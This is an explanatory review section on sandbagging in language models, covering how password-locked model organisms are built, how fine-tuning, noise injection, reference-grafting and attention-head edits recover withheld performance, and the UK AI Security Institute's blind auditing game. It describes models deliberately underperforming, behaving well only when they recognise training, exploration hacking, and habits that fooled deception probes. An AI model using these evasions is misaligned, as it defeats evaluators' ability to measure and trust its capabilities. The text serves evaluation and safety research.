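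An intervention can raise a model's score without recovering any withheld ability. Guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, while a model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score close to zero, so anything that scrambles its answers will raise its score towards 25%. (A score far below 25% is itself suspicious, because a model must be able to identify the right answers to avoid them so reliably.) Further training might also teach the model a skill that it lacked, and an intervention built from the test questions might give it the answers. Researchers therefore measure recovery on questions that were not used in the intervention, and try the same intervention on models that are not withholding performance.

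If an intervention recovers nothing, either the model lacks the capability or the intervention is too weak. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) cites an argument that editing weights or activations gives a conservative, upper-bound estimate of what a model can do. The estimate is conservative compared with prompting because an evaluator who can alter the model should get at least as much out of it as a user who cannot. But it is an upper bound only if no better intervention exists, and in several cases below, one method recovered almost none of the withheld performance while another recovered nearly all of it.

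### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Researchers usually compare other methods with fine-tuning. The evaluator collects demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. If the model was withholding performance, a little of this training may be enough to recover it.

To test that idea, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced password-locked models. They trained each model on two sets of examples:

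D_weak = {(x, y) : y is a weak model's answer to problem x}

D_strong = {(password + x + password, y) : y is a strong model's answer to problem x}

The model's accuracy with the password is the most that an elicitation method can be expected to recover. Researchers then try to unlock the model without the password and often report the share of the gap that they recover:

R = (accuracy after the intervention − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy).

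If a model scores 20% when locked, 90% with the password and 83% after an intervention, R is 63/70, or 0.9. An evaluator cannot calculate R for an unknown model, because the calculation requires the honest accuracy, which the evaluator is trying to find out.

In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, and GPT-4 supplied the demonstrations used to recover its hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues also tested competition mathematics, explanations of faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so recovery from so few demonstrations is evidence that the model already had the skill.

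Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. On the fault-finding task, accuracy improved after a few examples but stayed well below the ceiling. The strong performance on that task came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training favours the attempts that score well. Training the model to imitate written examples did not reach the same level.

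Demonstrations from one recognisable group of problems also unlocked performance on other groups, even those the researchers had locked with a different password. If a real sandbagging model behaved the same way, an evaluator might be able to recover its performance on dangerous tasks by demonstrating harmless ones.

Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, many of them wrong, the locked models ended up more accurate than Llama-7B but often far below their own maximum accuracy. Adding more of these answers did not close the gap.

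### Tasks without good demonstrations

Evaluators may have no good demonstrations for the capabilities that concern them most, because nobody can write examples of something that no person or trusted model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* gives this as the main case in which fine-tuning may be unreliable. The form of the reasoning can also be an obstacle. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* points out that future models may reason in idiosyncratic English, or in vectors instead of words, in which case a person who knows the right answer could not write out the steps in the form the model normally uses.

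Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because it needs only a way to judge answers. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the locked model on low-quality demonstrations and then rewarded its better attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the demonstrations were not too poor. Their quality matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen good answers only if the model sometimes produces them.

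In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) studied a harder situation, in which the supervisor is weaker than the model and cannot fully check its work. They trained model organisms to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, and used weaker AI models as supervisors. When the supervisor was moderately weaker, fine-tuning on its demonstrations recovered nearly all of the hidden performance. When it was much weaker, fine-tuning alone fell short, but reinforcement learning afterwards closed the remaining gap.

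The order of the two stages mattered. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning almost always led to reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. Ryd and colleagues conclude that the weak demonstrations break the sandbagging habit, after which reinforcement learning can improve work the model is genuinely attempting.

The method failed when a model could distinguish training from deployment, because it could then perform well during training and sandbag again afterwards. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants the model to do useful work. It matters less for a capability evaluation, as long as the evaluator can grade the answers given during training, because solving a problem in training shows that the model can solve it, even if it later fails the same problem.

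The sandbagging trained into these organisms, too, may be easier to break than a strategy a model developed itself. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* adds that the tasks were short and single-step, whereas a long programming or research task offers many more places to hide a deliberate error.

### Noise injection

Noise injection requires no demonstrations. Tice, Kreer and colleagues introduced it in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024). It relies on random noise disrupting the model's suppression of an answer before it disrupts the model's ability to find one.

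The evaluator first measures the model's accuracy on a benchmark, then adds a small random number to every weight:

w′ = w + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²).

The notation means that ε comes from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The evaluator runs the benchmark again, repeats it with several random seeds, and does the same for a range of values of σ. Small values change almost nothing and large ones ruin the model, so any benefit should appear in between. The result is the improvement ratio:

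improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise.

If accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the ratio is 1.25. A model that isn't sandbagging should only get worse as the noise increases, so its ratio should stay near 1. Tice and colleagues found that noise could raise the multiple-choice scores of models they had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, and that this distinguished them from ordinary models.

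However, taking the best of many runs inflates the ratio. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 40%, the standard error of a score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. Suppose a model that withholds nothing is tested at five noise levels with five seeds each, and the noise changes which questions it gets right but not its average accuracy. If the 25 scores vary independently, the highest will be about two standard errors above the mean, close to 50%. The expected ratio is then about 1.24, almost the same as in the example above. The inflation is smaller if the noise leaves most answers unchanged, because the scores then vary less.

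Averaging the five seeds at each noise level before choosing the best level reduces the expected ratio to about 1.06. It is better to choose the noise level on one set of questions and measure the improvement on another, which removes the bias. Running the same sweep on a model known to be honest is a further check. The ratio also depends heavily on the starting score. A model that scores 2% by avoiding the right answers will reach a ratio above 12 if noise reduces it to guessing.

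Later comparisons have been less favourable to noise. On 11 password-locked models, Le and colleagues found that noise recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap, less than random guessing would have. In their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap was 98 percentage points, so the locked accuracy was at most 2%, and guessing would have counted as recovering about a quarter of the gap. The noise was probably too weak to disturb the lock, and testing a wider range of noise levels might have had more effect.

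In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four models to sandbag on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and added noise that they had tuned on separate questions. The results were mixed. Noise raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 56% but Mistral-24B's only from 24% to 33%, and it slightly lowered GPT-OSS-20B's. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 17% to 41% on average, with very large differences between trials.

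Noise may also work better for short answers than for long ones. Le and colleagues cite work by Fabien Roger in which noise gave little improvement on mathematics problems that require written reasoning. A model writing a long solution under noise has many chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

### Steering and reference-grafting

Activation steering, which researchers also use against evaluation awareness, adds αv to each activation h at some layer. To recover performance, the evaluator can use a difference of means as the direction:

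v = mean(h_honest) − mean(h_sandbag).

A larger α pushes the activations further in the honest direction, but too large a push can turn the output into nonsense.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Le and colleagues, that earlier study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden capabilities but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code. It therefore recommended fine-tuning.

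Le and colleagues dispute the finding on steering. Their method, reference-grafting, sets a coordinate to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount:

h → h − (h · v)v + t\*v, where v has length 1.

The product h · v is the activation's coordinate along v. The graft replaces this coordinate with t\*, the average coordinate in the honest condition, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

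In a small Qwen model, accuracy depended on the value of the coordinate, which was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when the password was present. Le and colleagues moved the coordinate gradually from the first value to the second and measured accuracy along the way. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply at a coordinate of roughly 31, about 61% of the way across, and then levelled off. The table compares several edits, using invented amounts for the two additions.

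| Edit | New coordinate | Past the step at about 31? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −28 | No |
| Remove the direction | 0 | No |
| Add 40 | 12 | No |
| Add 80 | 52 | Yes |
| Graft the honest value | 68 | Yes |

Le and colleagues argue that ordinary steering failed in the earlier work because it did not reach the honest value. The table suggests that a large enough addition could also work. Their comparison across 11 models tests removal but not addition, so it does not show whether steering failed because it used addition or only because the addition was too weak. Removing the direction recovered between 6% and 101% of the gap, depending on the model, which is consistent with zero being on the honest side of the step in some models and on the locked side in others.

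The researchers graft at up to five layers. At each step they add the layer that brings the model's answer probabilities closest to those in the honest condition. On the 11 models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.

Several controls make it unlikely that the graft supplied the answers. It writes the same value t\* for every question, so it carries no information about which option is right. Grafting along a random direction recovered about 0%, which shows that not just any disturbance works. The graft also left accuracy intact when the password was present. Le and colleagues also applied the method to two password-locked Mistral models released by the *Elicitation Game* team, and recovered 99% and 94% of the gap. On a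 third released model, Gemma-2-9B, they recovered only 44%.

A direction derived from school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology and computer security when the researchers had locked both subjects in the same model. This could help an evaluator who has honest examples only for harmless questions. Transferring the direction between separately trained models worked less well, with a recovery of 48% to 76%.

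Evaluators cannot yet use these results directly, because Le and colleagues obtained the honest activations by entering the password, and an evaluator who had the password would not need another way to recover the performance. When the researchers estimated a direction without the password, they recovered about 28% of the gap. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples are enough to fit the direction, but a model that always sandbags provides no honest examples. Grafting recovers as much performance as fine-tuning, but it requires occasions on which the model does the task without sandbagging, whereas fine-tuning requires someone who can do the task.

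The experiments suggest that if a suspect model learned to sandbag in training, an evaluator could not get the needed contrast by asking it to sandbag and then asking it to do its best. Le and colleagues derived one direction from prompted sandbagging and another from fine-tuned sandbagging in the same base models. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.06 and 0.13, not far above the 0.03 for random directions. Grafting along the prompted direction recovered about 0% of the performance that fine-tuning had locked. This may help explain why probes trained on prompted sandbagging did not work on Oak, the fine-tuned sandbagger in the AI Security Institute's tests.

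Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models that sandbag whenever the prompt mentions an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when these models answered with a single letter. In three of four training runs of a variant that wrote free text, no graft worked while keeping the output fluent. On code, grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap for three models that specialise in programming, but 39% for a general model. It also made the general model's code worse when the password was present.

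Grafting failed on circuit-broken models. Circuit breaking is further training that pushes a model's activations away from their original values, in this case whenever the password is absent. On a released circuit-broken model, the graft seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only the probability of each answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent answers recovered 35% of the gap. An evaluator who relies on answer letters alone could overstate how much performance an intervention has restored.

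### Choosing where to intervene

A graft can succeed at one layer and fail at the next, so it would help evaluators to be able to predict which layer will work. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) propose a two-stage explanation in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. Early layers detect the condition for sandbagging, such as a missing password, and record it along one direction in the activations. A later layer reads that record and determines the answer.

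This predicts that a single graft will work between the last layer that writes the sandbagging signal and the first layer that uses it. If the evaluator grafts too early, later layers can write the signal again, and if the evaluator grafts too late, the model has already chosen its answer and stored it elsewhere in the activations.

Tan and colleagues tested this on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They chose one layer using 20 questions and measured recovery on other questions. A single graft recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On a second set of science questions, the same graft layers reached the 70% threshold in 25 of the 33 runs, with a median of 82%.

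The layer with the strongest sandbagging signal predicted the best layer for grafting well, with a correlation of 0.84 across the runs. The predicted range of layers where grafts would work, from the signal's peak to the point where the model settles on its answer, was less accurate. In one Llama-3-8B run, this range was about layers 15 to 22, but grafts worked from layer 11 to layer 19. In a Qwen run, the model was still writing the signal after it had begun to choose an answer. Grafting one layer there recovered 44% of the gap, and grafting every layer in the upper two-thirds of the model recovered 95%. In 11 of the 33 runs, however, grafting only the best layer recovered more than grafting all of them together.

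A graft at one layer failed in all 15 runs with circuit-broken models. For those models and the fine-tuned ones, Tan and colleagues instead used context grafting, which stores the information the model computes from the password and inserts it while the model reads a question without the password. This restored all of the hidden performance. A string similar to the password but with the wrong digits worked just as well, and so did an unrelated word in the same format.

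Context grafting adds little to what an evaluator could learn by prompting. Tan and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, grafting gives the same output as typing the stored text before the question. Their result with wrong passwords therefore implies that an evaluator could have unlocked these models by typing a wrong password of the right form. The training examples contained either the correct password or no password, so the models never had to learn to reject a wrong one. A model that had learned to reject wrong passwords might be much harder to unlock by guessing.

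The single-layer method still needs an honest reference, because it derives both the direction and the graft value by comparing honest and sandbagging runs. Tan and colleagues leave open whether an evaluator could build a graft from correct answers alone.

Niyigaba and colleagues instead looked for the place to intervene among the model's attention heads, the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They recorded every head's output on 400 questions, once under an honest prompt and once under a sandbagging prompt. They then linked pairs of heads whose outputs varied together across the questions, kept the strongest quarter of the links, and grouped heads that shared many links.

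Sandbagging reduced the links within groups in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods. The reductions were small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points of a head's possible links. Rewording the honest prompt changed this share by at most 0.24 points, so wording alone does not explain the effect.

The researchers then selected the heads that had lost the most links and set their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt. On Mistral-24B, this raised accuracy under the sandbagging prompt from 24% to 53%, while zeroing randomly chosen heads left it at 22%. In a larger test on more than 13,000 questions, the gain was 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured the similarity between heads. Zeroing the selected heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points in the main tests, which suggests that these heads contribute more to the suppression than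 to the underlying knowledge.

Niyigaba and colleagues also trained small adjustments to the selected heads, using four demonstrations. The table gives the average accuracy on MMLU under the sandbagging prompt. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small number of added weights.

| Model | No intervention | Noise | LoRA fine-tuning | Trained adjustments to selected heads |
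|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

The adjustments did best on every model and varied less between trials. But four demonstrations are very few for multiple-choice questions, for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed several hundred, so the table shows an advantage when examples are scarce. Using 16 demonstrations did not reverse the result on Mistral-24B, though an evaluator with hundreds might see no difference.

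The test on two password-locked Mistral models was more realistic because the researchers did not use the password to find the heads. In place of an honest run, they used a response prefill, which starts the model's reply with a phrase committing it to give the correct answer. The trained adjustments reached 52% accuracy on both models, while full fine-tuning reached 28% on the first and 18% on the second.

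The prefill alone, however, scored 57% and 50%. Showing each model five solved examples in the prompt scored slightly higher, at 58% and 51%, and also setting the selected heads to zero added about one point at most. An evaluator without access to the models' internals could therefore have recovered nearly all the performance the white-box methods found in these two models, if they could write the start of the model's reply or put examples in its prompt.

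## A blind test of sandbagging detection by the UK AI Security Institute

In most of the experiments above, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging when they tested their methods. An evaluator would not know this, and might have to choose between methods that give conflicting answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published by Taylor and colleagues in December 2025, tested detection under those conditions. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. Auditors at the institute then tried to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made each model.

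The idea came from an earlier game in which blinded teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a comparison of auditing tools. That game had no benign models, so it did not penalise teams for being too suspicious. Taylor and colleagues added some so that false accusations would count against the auditors.

### The rules

To prove that its sandbaggers were withholding performance, the red team had to show that each one scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task when given its password, which could not contain any help with the task. A benign model could score no more than five points below the model that the red team had started from. This limit was necessary because nobody can reliably verify that a model has lost an ability rather than hiding it.

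The auditors received each model's weights and test transcripts, and could change any input. They could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weak model they knew to be benign. They were not allowed to compare the audited models with one another or try to work out which public models the red team had started from. These restrictions imitate a real evaluation, in which the evaluator has one untrusted model and no trusted model of similar ability.

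The red team chose five sets of tasks:

- BIG-Bench Hard, which tests common sense and reasoning in several steps
- BigCodeBench, in which the model completes computer programs
- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions
- 78 capture-the-flag security challenges from a benchmark called Intercode
- tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent

The test included hard tasks because mistakes on them look more natural. It also included security challenges and tic-tac-toe because a model can fail at them without stating anything false, which the red team expected to make deception probes less effective.

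For each model, the auditors estimated the probability that it was sandbagging, on each task and overall. To win, they had to give every sandbagger an overall probability of at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They did not learn their first-phase results until the game was over.

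### The outcome

| Model | What it was | Credence, first phase | Credence, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weak model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger that underperformed only on the security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives and repeated the answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; occasionally switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
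| Yew | Benign; a padded copy of the weak reference model | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If they had called every model benign, they would have been right about three. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their credences, because the rules rewarded only confident accusations.

The auditors' one correct verdict in the first phase was partly luck. They were most suspicious of Oak on BIG-Bench Hard, with a credence of 92% that it was sandbagging, but the red team had not trained Oak to underperform there. Oak did sandbag on the security challenges, where a different prompt had raised its score by eight points and the auditors' credence was 75%.

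The auditors' expectations strongly affected their judgement of Yew. The red team had made Yew by adding 300 layers to the auditors' trusted reference model. These layers pass their input through unchanged, so they raised the parameter count from 8 billion to 73 billion without changing what the model could do. The auditors expected a model of that size to do better than the reference. They found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, and they ended up 95% confident that it was sandbagging.

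### Transcripts and prompts

The auditors had done better in a trial game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, they became 91% confident that one of the sandbaggers was sandbagging. This model had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and some of its errors were obviously deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task required two. Their confidence was 49% for another sandbagger, which imitated weaker models, and no more than 30% for any benign model.

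For the final game, the red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model and gave two of the benign models odd habits. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but the benign models produced many false leads. An AI agent that searched the transcripts for the auditors reported strong evidence that Baobab was sandbagging on the science questions. It cited nonsensical arithmetic and suggested that Baobab had deliberately scored 49.9% to look neither weak nor strong.

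The auditors based most of their first-phase verdicts on tests that changed the prompt. They tried 16 system prompts, including a prayer, passages from the Psalms and instructions to perform badly. Such text should not help an honest model, so the auditors reasoned that any improvement would be a sign of sandbagging. But benign models improved too, sometimes by more than Cedar did. The reference model did little to show how large an improvement was normal, because different benign models responded to different prompts.

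Prompting could have helped the auditors detect sandbagging if they had been able to compare each suspect model with its original. Taylor and colleagues later found that new prompts generally improved the sandbaggers' performance more than the original model's. But an outside evaluator is unlikely to have a version of the same model that is equally capable and known to be benign.

### Why the auditors set the probes aside

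Deception probes gave the auditors better information about Cedar than either the transcripts or the prompts. The auditors trained probes at a middle layer and the final layer of each model, using true and false statements as Apollo Research had done. Cedar's scores were high on many tasks at both layers, relative to both ordinary chat and the reference model, and no other model's scores were as consistently high. The auditors nevertheless gave Cedar a credence of 25% and wrote in their report that it was "the only model that should be deployed".

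Taylor and colleagues later used the password to check the probes' results. Cedar's probe scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it was unlocked. The weights are the same in both conditions, so the probes were not simply detecting fine-tuning. The difference remained when the researchers separated right answers from wrong ones, so the probes were not merely detecting errors either. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

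The auditors could not make these checks during the game. They had no confirmed examples of the suspect models sandbagging without being told to, so they tested the probes on 53 artificial conversations and on models instructed to sandbag. If a probe worked, its scores should rise as the model's performance fell. Even when a probe passed, the auditors were unsure what it had learned to detect. Taylor and colleagues think that examining more closely which words received high scores would have given the auditors more confidence, though not indisputable evidence.

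The instructed-sandbagging test did prevent a mistake with Oak. Oak's deception scores did not rise when the auditors told it to underperform, so they ignored its probes. The later check with the password confirmed that they were right, as the probes gave no higher scores when Oak was sandbagging. Passing the test would still have been limited evidence, because Le and colleagues found that the activation directions for prompted and trained sandbagging have little in common.

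The auditors also had difficulty deciding what counted as a high score. Their baseline was a small set of harmless conversations about topics such as the capital of France and the benefits of exercise. Maple's final-layer scores were high by comparison, which made the auditors more suspicious of it. When the researchers replaced the baseline with the Alpaca chat data, which is larger and more varied, Maple's scores were no longer high by comparison.

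A better baseline would not completely remove the difficulty. Its tasks should resemble the evaluation as closely as possible, but the model must not be sandbagging on them, and an evaluator cannot be sure of that. Suppose a probe's average score is 3 on an evaluation and 1 on ordinary chat. The difference of 2 looks suspicious. But if the model is also sandbagging in chat, and the average there is 3 as well, the difference is zero and the evaluator sees nothing unusual.

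The red team had also given Baobab and Oak habits that it expected to confuse the probes. Both models used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, including the wrong ones. The probes gave high scores to many of these passages. The auditors could see what caused the false alarms but had no clean way to filter them out and check whether a real signal remained.

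The rules prohibited the red team from training its models to evade white-box detectors, so it caused these problems only by giving the models unusual writing habits. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom call the double negatives surprisingly effective. The double negatives can explain the false alarms on Baobab, but not why the probes failed altogether on Oak, which had the same habits.

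### Training on one example

In the second phase, the auditors relied mainly on fine-tuning. For each model and task, they looked for a question that the model usually got wrong but a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, answered reliably. They trained the audited model repeatedly on Claude's solution to that one question, then measured its accuracy on the whole task. The rules allowed up to 16 examples, but the auditors used one because they expected it to restore a sandbagging model's performance without teaching a benign model very much.

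The table shows some of the results. The auditors ran out of time during the game, so the researchers obtained the results for Yew, the security challenges and tic-tac-toe afterwards.

| Model and task | Before training | After one example | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Cedar, security challenges | 31% | 59% | 58% |
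| Oak, security challenges | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab, science questions | 55% | 65% | Benign |
| Yew, science questions | 26% | 35% | Benign |
| Reference model, BIG-Bench Hard | 61% | 71% | Benign |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | Benign |

Training on one example raised Cedar's score on every task above the level it reached with its password. The gains were larger on the tasks where it was withholding more. These results led the auditors to raise their credence that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Maple improved little on the tasks they had time to train it on, and they lowered their credence that it was sandbagging from 91% to 49%.

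Baobab was not sandbagging, but it gained 10 points on the science questions and the auditors continued to accuse it. The reference model's 10-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard had already shown that benign models could improve this much. Part of each gain may also be an artefact of the method, because the auditors tested several checkpoints from each training run and kept the one that scored highest on the evaluation. This favours lucky results, as does keeping the best of many noise runs.

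Gains in tic-tac-toe, such as Baobab's rise from 28% to 98%, had a simpler cause. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by copying the game in the training example. Neither result is evidence that the model had been hiding an ability to play the game.

One-example training raised Oak's score on the security challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a result could mislead an evaluator about the amount of sandbagging. The original Llama model scored 56% on these challenges, so the red team's training had removed about 15 points that the password did not restore. One-example training also improved the original model, from 57% to 63% in a separate measurement, which is close to Oak's final score of 64%. Oak's gain therefore probably came from a mixture of recovering withheld performance,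 reversing accidental damage from the red team's training, and ordinary improvement.

The auditors had no time to train any model on the security challenges, so they tried examples from other tasks. A single solved science question raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 points. Examples from BIG-Bench Hard and BigCodeBench had no effect on Oak's score. The auditors took this as evidence that Oak was not sandbagging and lowered their credence that it was from 93% to 49%, which changed their verdict from correct to wrong.

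This result limits what evaluators can expect from training on harmless demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that examples of one kind of problem could unlock performance on others, but their models were underperforming on all of them. Oak underperformed on only one kind of task, so training it on other tasks gave it no underperformance to unlearn. An evaluator who trains a model on harmless biology to unlock its hazardous biology capabilities could have the same problem.

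The auditors also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger improved, and scores on most tasks declined. Earlier studies had recovered hidden performance this way, often using training data much closer to the evaluation. OpenAI's practice of testing a version of a model that almost never refuses might therefore not expose a sandbagger like Cedar.

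### Methods tried after the game

After the auditors learned the answers, both teams investigated other methods that might have helped. They trained new probes on examples of prompted sandbagging, using transcripts from the weak reference model. These probes scored Cedar higher than the reference model on the security challenges and tic-tac-toe, but they missed its sandbagging on BIG-Bench Hard and did not detect Oak. The new probes were about as useful as the deception probes.

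The researchers also applied a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model. Goodfire had automatically labelled its 65,536 features. On each of 100 ordinary chat prompts, Cedar's ten most active features included one labelled as explaining a programming error. Oak's ten most active features included one for careful, hedged language on 99 of the prompts and one for rejecting the user's request on 60. The original model's most active features mostly concerned ordinary reasoning and formatting.

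These labels are weak evidence, though they might reasonably have made an auditor suspicious. Cedar's second most common feature was labelled "Indonesian and Malay language grammatical particles", which has no obvious connection with what Cedar was doing. When the original model took the evaluations, its strongest feature was for explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although it never explicitly refused. An auditor who saw the same result in an unknown model could have falsely accused it of sandbagging.

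The experiment could not measure how often such false accusations would occur. The researchers did not apply an autoencoder to the three benign models, each of which came from a different original model. They disagreed about how useful the method would have been in the game. Taylor and Bloom describe the investigation as fairly quick and think more work might show that the method is more useful.

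With noise injection, the mean improvement ratio was only slightly higher on tasks where the models were sandbagging (1.094) than on other tasks (1.038). The reported margins of 0.116 and 0.076 are both larger than the difference between the means. If they are standard deviations, an evaluator could infer little from a single ratio. Models that the researchers had merely prompted to sandbag typically reached a ratio of about 2.

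Noise also improved the sandbaggers' scores after the researchers had unlocked them. The ratio was highest on the tasks where a model scored furthest below the original Llama, with a correlation of 0.74, and this pattern was similar for locked and unlocked models. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise can show where a model is underperforming but not whether the underperformance is deliberate. The method also required a lot of compute, especially on the long security challenges.

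These results show only that the researchers could find something with a method when they knew where to look. In the game, the auditors would have had to choose the right features or noise settings in advance and decide how much to trust them.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Detecting sandbagging means separating models that withhold performance from those that do not, so missed sandbaggers and false accusations both count as failures. Removing sandbagging only requires that no model still underperforms at the end. One correct example of the task removed the sandbagging from Cedar and Oak, but benign models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that removing sandbagging may be more tractable than detecting it.

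This is often enough for a capability finding. Baobab's gain from 55% to 65% was a false alarm as a sign of sandbagging, but 65% is still the better estimate of how many science questions it can answer, whatever caused the lower score. An evaluator would have to exclude gains like the tic-tac-toe result, where the example had supplied the winning moves.

The paper recommends that developers investigate this kind of training, using examples from the evaluation itself, as a way to remove both sandbagging and unintentional underperformance before they test for dangerous capabilities. The training has the same limits as other fine-tuning. There may be no one who can write a good example answer for open-ended research, and training a reasoning model on another model's solutions might disrupt its distinctive way of working. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*,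 a summary of the project, adds that outside testers do not always have permission to train the models they examine.

Detection is still needed even if sandbagging can be removed. The AI Security Institute points out that a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways, which a developer would want to know even after recovering the correct score. Evaluators also need a way to check that the removal worked, since they have no password score to compare with.

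A model might also resist the training by performing well only when it recognises that it is in training, as happened in Ryd and colleagues' experiments. If the evaluator uses reinforcement learning, the model could avoid good answers so consistently that there is nothing to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which reasoning models deliberately underperformed in this way and reinforcement learning failed to recover their capabilities. Those experiments do not show that such models would resist fine-tuning on correct examples, which does not require the model to produce a good answer first.

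### How far the results apply

The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. But a model that began to sandbag on its own would probably have to work out when and how to do it. Its written reasoning might reveal the plan, so in that respect the game may have been harder than a real audit. Such a model might also adapt to the evaluator's attempts to recover its performance, so the success of one-example training in the game may overstate how well the method would work on it.

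Cedar and Oak may have imitated the weaker model automatically, without representing themselves as sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom consider this an important limitation and think several methods, including questioning the model, might work better on a model that understood what it was doing. They have released another sandbagger, Willow, which is more likely to understand this but was not ready in time for the game.

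The researchers also question whether the game's sandbaggers and benign models were distinct enough. A password-locked model performs better under some circumstances than others, and so does any model that responds well to a new prompt. Training the benign models to their full ability beforehand would have reduced the false alarms. But a real model may be under-elicited for innocent reasons, and an evaluator would still have to distinguish that from sandbagging.

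Both sandbaggers were built from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and other models might respond differently. Tan and colleagues later built 48 sandbagging organisms from three original models, but those models were much smaller, and the main tests used only multiple-choice science questions. The auditing game used only tasks with checkable answers, so it provides no evidence about sandbagging on open-ended work.

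Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any method detects sandbagging or raises a false alarm, because they had only ten models across the trial and final games and one team of auditors. The same auditors could not repeat the game, since they would know the answers. Other researchers have replaced human auditors with AI agents, which can play the same game many times, as *AuditBench* describes. Taylor and colleagues see this as a possible way to estimate detection rates, but judged in 2025 that such agents still had severe limitations and that people remained better at detection.

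## Reading knowledge that a model does not state

Training on one example restored much of Cedar's performance, but it required a correct solution and permission to change the model. An evaluator might instead look for the withheld answer in the model's activations while it writes a wrong one. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally but does not report. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge", after a 2021 technical report from the Alignment Research Center.

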